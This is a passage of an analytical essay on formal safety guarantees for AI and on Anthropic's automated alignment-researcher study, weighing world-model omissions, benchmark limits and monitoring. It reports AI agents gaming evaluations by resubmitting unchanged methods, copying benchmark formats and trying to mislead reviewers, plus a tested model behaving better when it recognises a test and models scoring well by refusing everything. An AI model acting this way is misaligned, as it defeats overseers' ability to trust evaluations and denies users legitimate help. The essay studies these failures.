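An omission like this is more dangerous if an AI searches for the best policy that passes the check. With the vent open, the heater has to run every second hour instead of every third. Both policies can be proved harmless in the original model, but keeping the vent closed uses a third less gas. A search that rewards low gas use will therefore choose the closed vent, much as AlphaEvolve's search found flaws in its evaluators.

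Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate omissions, and their definition requires the world model to cover all potential future effects "relevant to the safety specification". The verifier can't check this, because it has no access to the real flat. And if the safety specification mentions only temperature, a model that leaves out carbon monoxide arguably still meets the requirement, because carbon monoxide isn't relevant to that specification. Someone therefore has to both define harm broadly enough and model every way it could happen.

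In their appendix, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a more general definition of harm, which they call only a starting point. Each outcome gets a value between 0 and 1, and the model includes a default value for what is normal in the situation. An action causes harm if it leads to an outcome below the default and another action would have led to a better one. This definition works only if the values and the default are sensible. If someone sets the default to 0, no outcome can be below it, so every AI system provably never causes harm under this definition.

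### What carries over from mathematics

**The length of the statement** is one of the main differences. A person can rely on a proof of thousands of lines if the theorem takes only a few. The heater theorem also fits on one line, but its statement includes the world model, so a reader has to check that too. For a medical AI, Dalrymple and colleagues propose a world model that includes human physiology and disease, and few people could read such a model and notice what is missing.

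Definitions are also less stable in alignment research than in mathematics. People disagree about borderline cases of harm, and the world that a model describes can change. For example, Dalrymple and colleagues mention that drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them. A proof that assumed the old behaviour would still be valid but would no longer apply to the roads.

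Someone other than the solver can sometimes pose an alignment problem beforehand. For example, a benchmark for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to comply with harmful requests) can exist before anyone trains a model to resist them. But researchers have not agreed on a formal statement of what it means for a general-purpose AI system to be safe, comparable to the official description of the Navier–Stokes problem.

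Expert judgement helps in some cases. A heating engineer would immediately ask about carbon monoxide, just as Gowers and Myers would have noticed a wrong answer to an Olympiad problem. Other judgements are harder. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success. It argues that alignment research includes many fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. For instance, researchers may have to decide whether an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model is evidence about a much more capable one.

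An error that is corrected late can also do more harm in alignment research than in mathematics. The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture was public for three days and hurt nobody. If a false safety result leads a company to release a dangerous AI system, the damage may happen before anyone finds the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues therefore argue that alignment researchers can't rely on repeated trial and error as physicists do. This matters most for systems that could cause irreversible harm. If a fix for flattery fails, by contrast, the company can usually retrain the model.

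### Objections to guaranteed safe AI

*Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, an essay by Andrew Dickson, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The verification showed that certain faults in the code would not make the software fail, but not that the landing would succeed. According to one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails.

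Dickson also doubts that anyone can build the necessary world models. Dalrymple and colleagues propose using such models, for example, to check whether a DNA sequence is dangerous before a machine produces it. Dickson argues that precisely predicting how a new virus affects people would require simulating a whole human body, with its roughly 36 trillion cells, over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell.

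A reply published with the essay calls this a straw man, because Dalrymple and colleagues also propose narrower guarantees, such as a machine that provably can't make certain pathogens. The reply is right that such a guarantee needs no simulated body, since a program can compare each order with a list of forbidden sequences. But the 2024 paper also contains the broader proposal, an AI system that would verify that a sequence's risk of harmful applications stays below a set limit. The narrower guarantee is more realistic, but it covers only the sequences on the list, so a dangerous sequence that nobody has listed would pass, just as carbon monoxide did.

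In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds raises a similar objection about biology and says the proposal asks for "a thousand years of progress". He broadly supports using AI to write verified software, but doesn't think it can replace work on AI safety. So the two sides largely agree about narrow uses, such as login systems that provably reject anyone without the right credentials, but disagree about whether proofs can cover what a general AI system does to people.

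Dalrymple and colleagues had already replied to the objection that the world is too complex to model, partly by pointing out that a guarantee can account for uncertainty. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system with a proof for *n* steps is safe with probability at least (1 − ε)*ⁿ*. The heater makes 8,760 hourly decisions in a year. If ε is one in a million, the guaranteed probability of safety for the year is 99.1%, but if ε is one in 10,000, it is 42%. Dickson therefore overstates the proposal when he describes its advocates as mostly hoping for failure rates of zero, since their definition allows probabilities. But someone has to estimate ε, and a designer who forgot about carbon monoxide would estimate it far too low.

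They also argue that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, which would mean that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This doesn't quite follow, because a successful plan requires an accurate model of only that plan's effects, whereas a guarantee has to cover everything the system might do. The accurate model may also exist only inside the AI, in a form that nobody can read.

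Their most convincing reply is that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit, so other people can examine and challenge them. This works better for assumptions somebody wrote down than for effects nobody considered. For example, the assumption that the flat has no carbon monoxide appears nowhere in the heater file.

Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend monitoring AI systems in use and switching to a trustworthy backup if the world model proves inaccurate. Monitoring would catch many errors, but only those that affect something the monitor measures. In the flat, the thermometer's readings would match the model's predictions every hour while the gas built up.

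### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Chen and colleagues' August 2026 study, published by Anthropic, shows how this kind of checking works with evaluators instead of proofs. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train small language models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users' false beliefs) and compliance with jailbreaks. Each method could use about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor.

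For each behaviour, the score combined results from three to five benchmarks. Each result was the fraction of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that the method closed. If the untrained model scored 0.4 out of 1 and the trained one 0.7, the method closed half the gap. The combined score was the geometric mean of these fractions, which is 0 if any benchmark shows no improvement, so a method couldn't make up for failure on one benchmark with success on another.

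The agents did not write the benchmarks, most of which came from earlier work by other researchers. The team read about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each benchmark before using it. The agents knew the benchmarks' names but were not supposed to see the test questions. Because the benchmarks were public and the agents could search the web, another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 read the code for each method and rejected any that used benchmark data.

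**The methods mostly kept their gains on new tests.** For all ten behaviours, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Some of these tests were closely related to the ones the agents had worked on. The new test for power seeking, for example, used other games from the same benchmark. The team also used Petri, a tool in which an AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and an AI judge scores the responses. The selected methods beat the untrained models in almost every Petri comparison.

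Several benchmarks were necessary for this. When the agents worked on a single benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material that a model processes), their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on it. On two related benchmarks, the same method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse than before on the other (−11.9%).

Another experiment exposed a flaw in some jailbreak benchmarks. They contain only harmful requests, so a model can get a perfect score by refusing everything. On HarmBench, one of these benchmarks, methods that failed a separate check that models still answered harmless requests closed 80.1% of the gap, while those that passed closed 28.6%. Without this check, the evaluator would have given higher scores to models that were safer mainly because they were less useful.

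Higher scores also didn't always mean better behaviour. For two of the ten behaviours, the team ran Petri on methods from different parts of the ranking. Petri scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer:

| Position in the ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Best method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

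Most of the improvement came in the lower half of the ranking. In the upper half, the benchmarks may have stopped measuring what Petri measures, or the small models may have been close to the safest behaviour they could learn. Chen and colleagues write that four methods for each behaviour are too few to tell which explanation is right.

Some agents tried to cheat, and the team flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%) for this. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases, agents imitated the format of a benchmark in their training data, and in eight they tried to mislead the reviewer, with some cases belonging to more than one group. Only one of the 39 reached the top three in its ranking, and none became a method that the team reported. The true number of attempts may be higher,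 because AI models did the monitoring and could have missed some. Chen and colleagues also warn that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

Anthropic's announcement, *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, makes a stronger claim than the evidence supports. It states that Claude found fixes "without degrading capabilities", whereas the paper's wording is "largely preserving". All ten reported methods lowered the model's score on a test of following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. They still passed because the test was too small to reliably detect drops of less than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues write that the check "rules out a collapse rather than certifying that capability is unchanged".

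### When the AI writes or judges the specification

People chose the benchmarks in the main experiments, but AI models had a larger role in a later one. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the trained model reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. The agents were directly optimising the Petri score, so it was no longer an independent test, as it had been in the main experiments. Relying on the 65% also means trusting the AI models that invented the scenarios and judged the responses.

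Chen and colleagues suggest that future tools could automatically turn a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a full evaluation, which would help when no benchmark exists yet. But if an AI system both writes the evaluation and finds the fix, it can make the same mistake in both. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file `scheming_test.py`. The name could reveal to the model under test that researchers are checking whether it secretly pursues its own goals, and the model might then behave better than usual. A human researcher probably wouldn't make this mistake, so a human reviewer might not look for it.

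Dalrymple and colleagues also want AI systems to help write safety specifications. They suggest, for example, that an AI could look for cases in which two proposed specifications give different results, and people could decide which result is right. If one definition of harm included carbon monoxide and the other didn't, the closed vent would be such a case. But this comparison can't reveal an effect that both definitions leave out.

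Another suggestion, replacing old software with verified software, depends more on the AI. The AI would infer from the old code what it was meant to do, then prove that the new code does that. Suppose a shop gives a discount on orders of 100 euros or more, but a programmer's mistake limits it to orders above 100 euros. An AI that has only the code may conclude that the shop intended this limit, and the new software would then provably repeat the mistake. The process Dalrymple and colleagues describe includes discussions with the people concerned, so someone from the shop could correct the rule if the AI asked about orders of exactly 100 euros.

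Another proposed method trains the AI that translates mathematics into formal statements. If a prover can prove a translated statement, and the statement is as useful for proving other results as the original was, the translation counts as correct and becomes training data. The usefulness test would exclude some bad translations. But provers often succeed because the translator made the statement too easy, so this method could teach the translator to make similar mistakes.

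A flaw in an AI-written metric can affect many results at once. Suppose ten studies support the claim that a new AI system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is about one in ten million. But suppose all ten use the same metric, which has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that would make them all misleading. The chance that all ten are misleading is then at least 10%, even if every calculation in them passes an automatic check.
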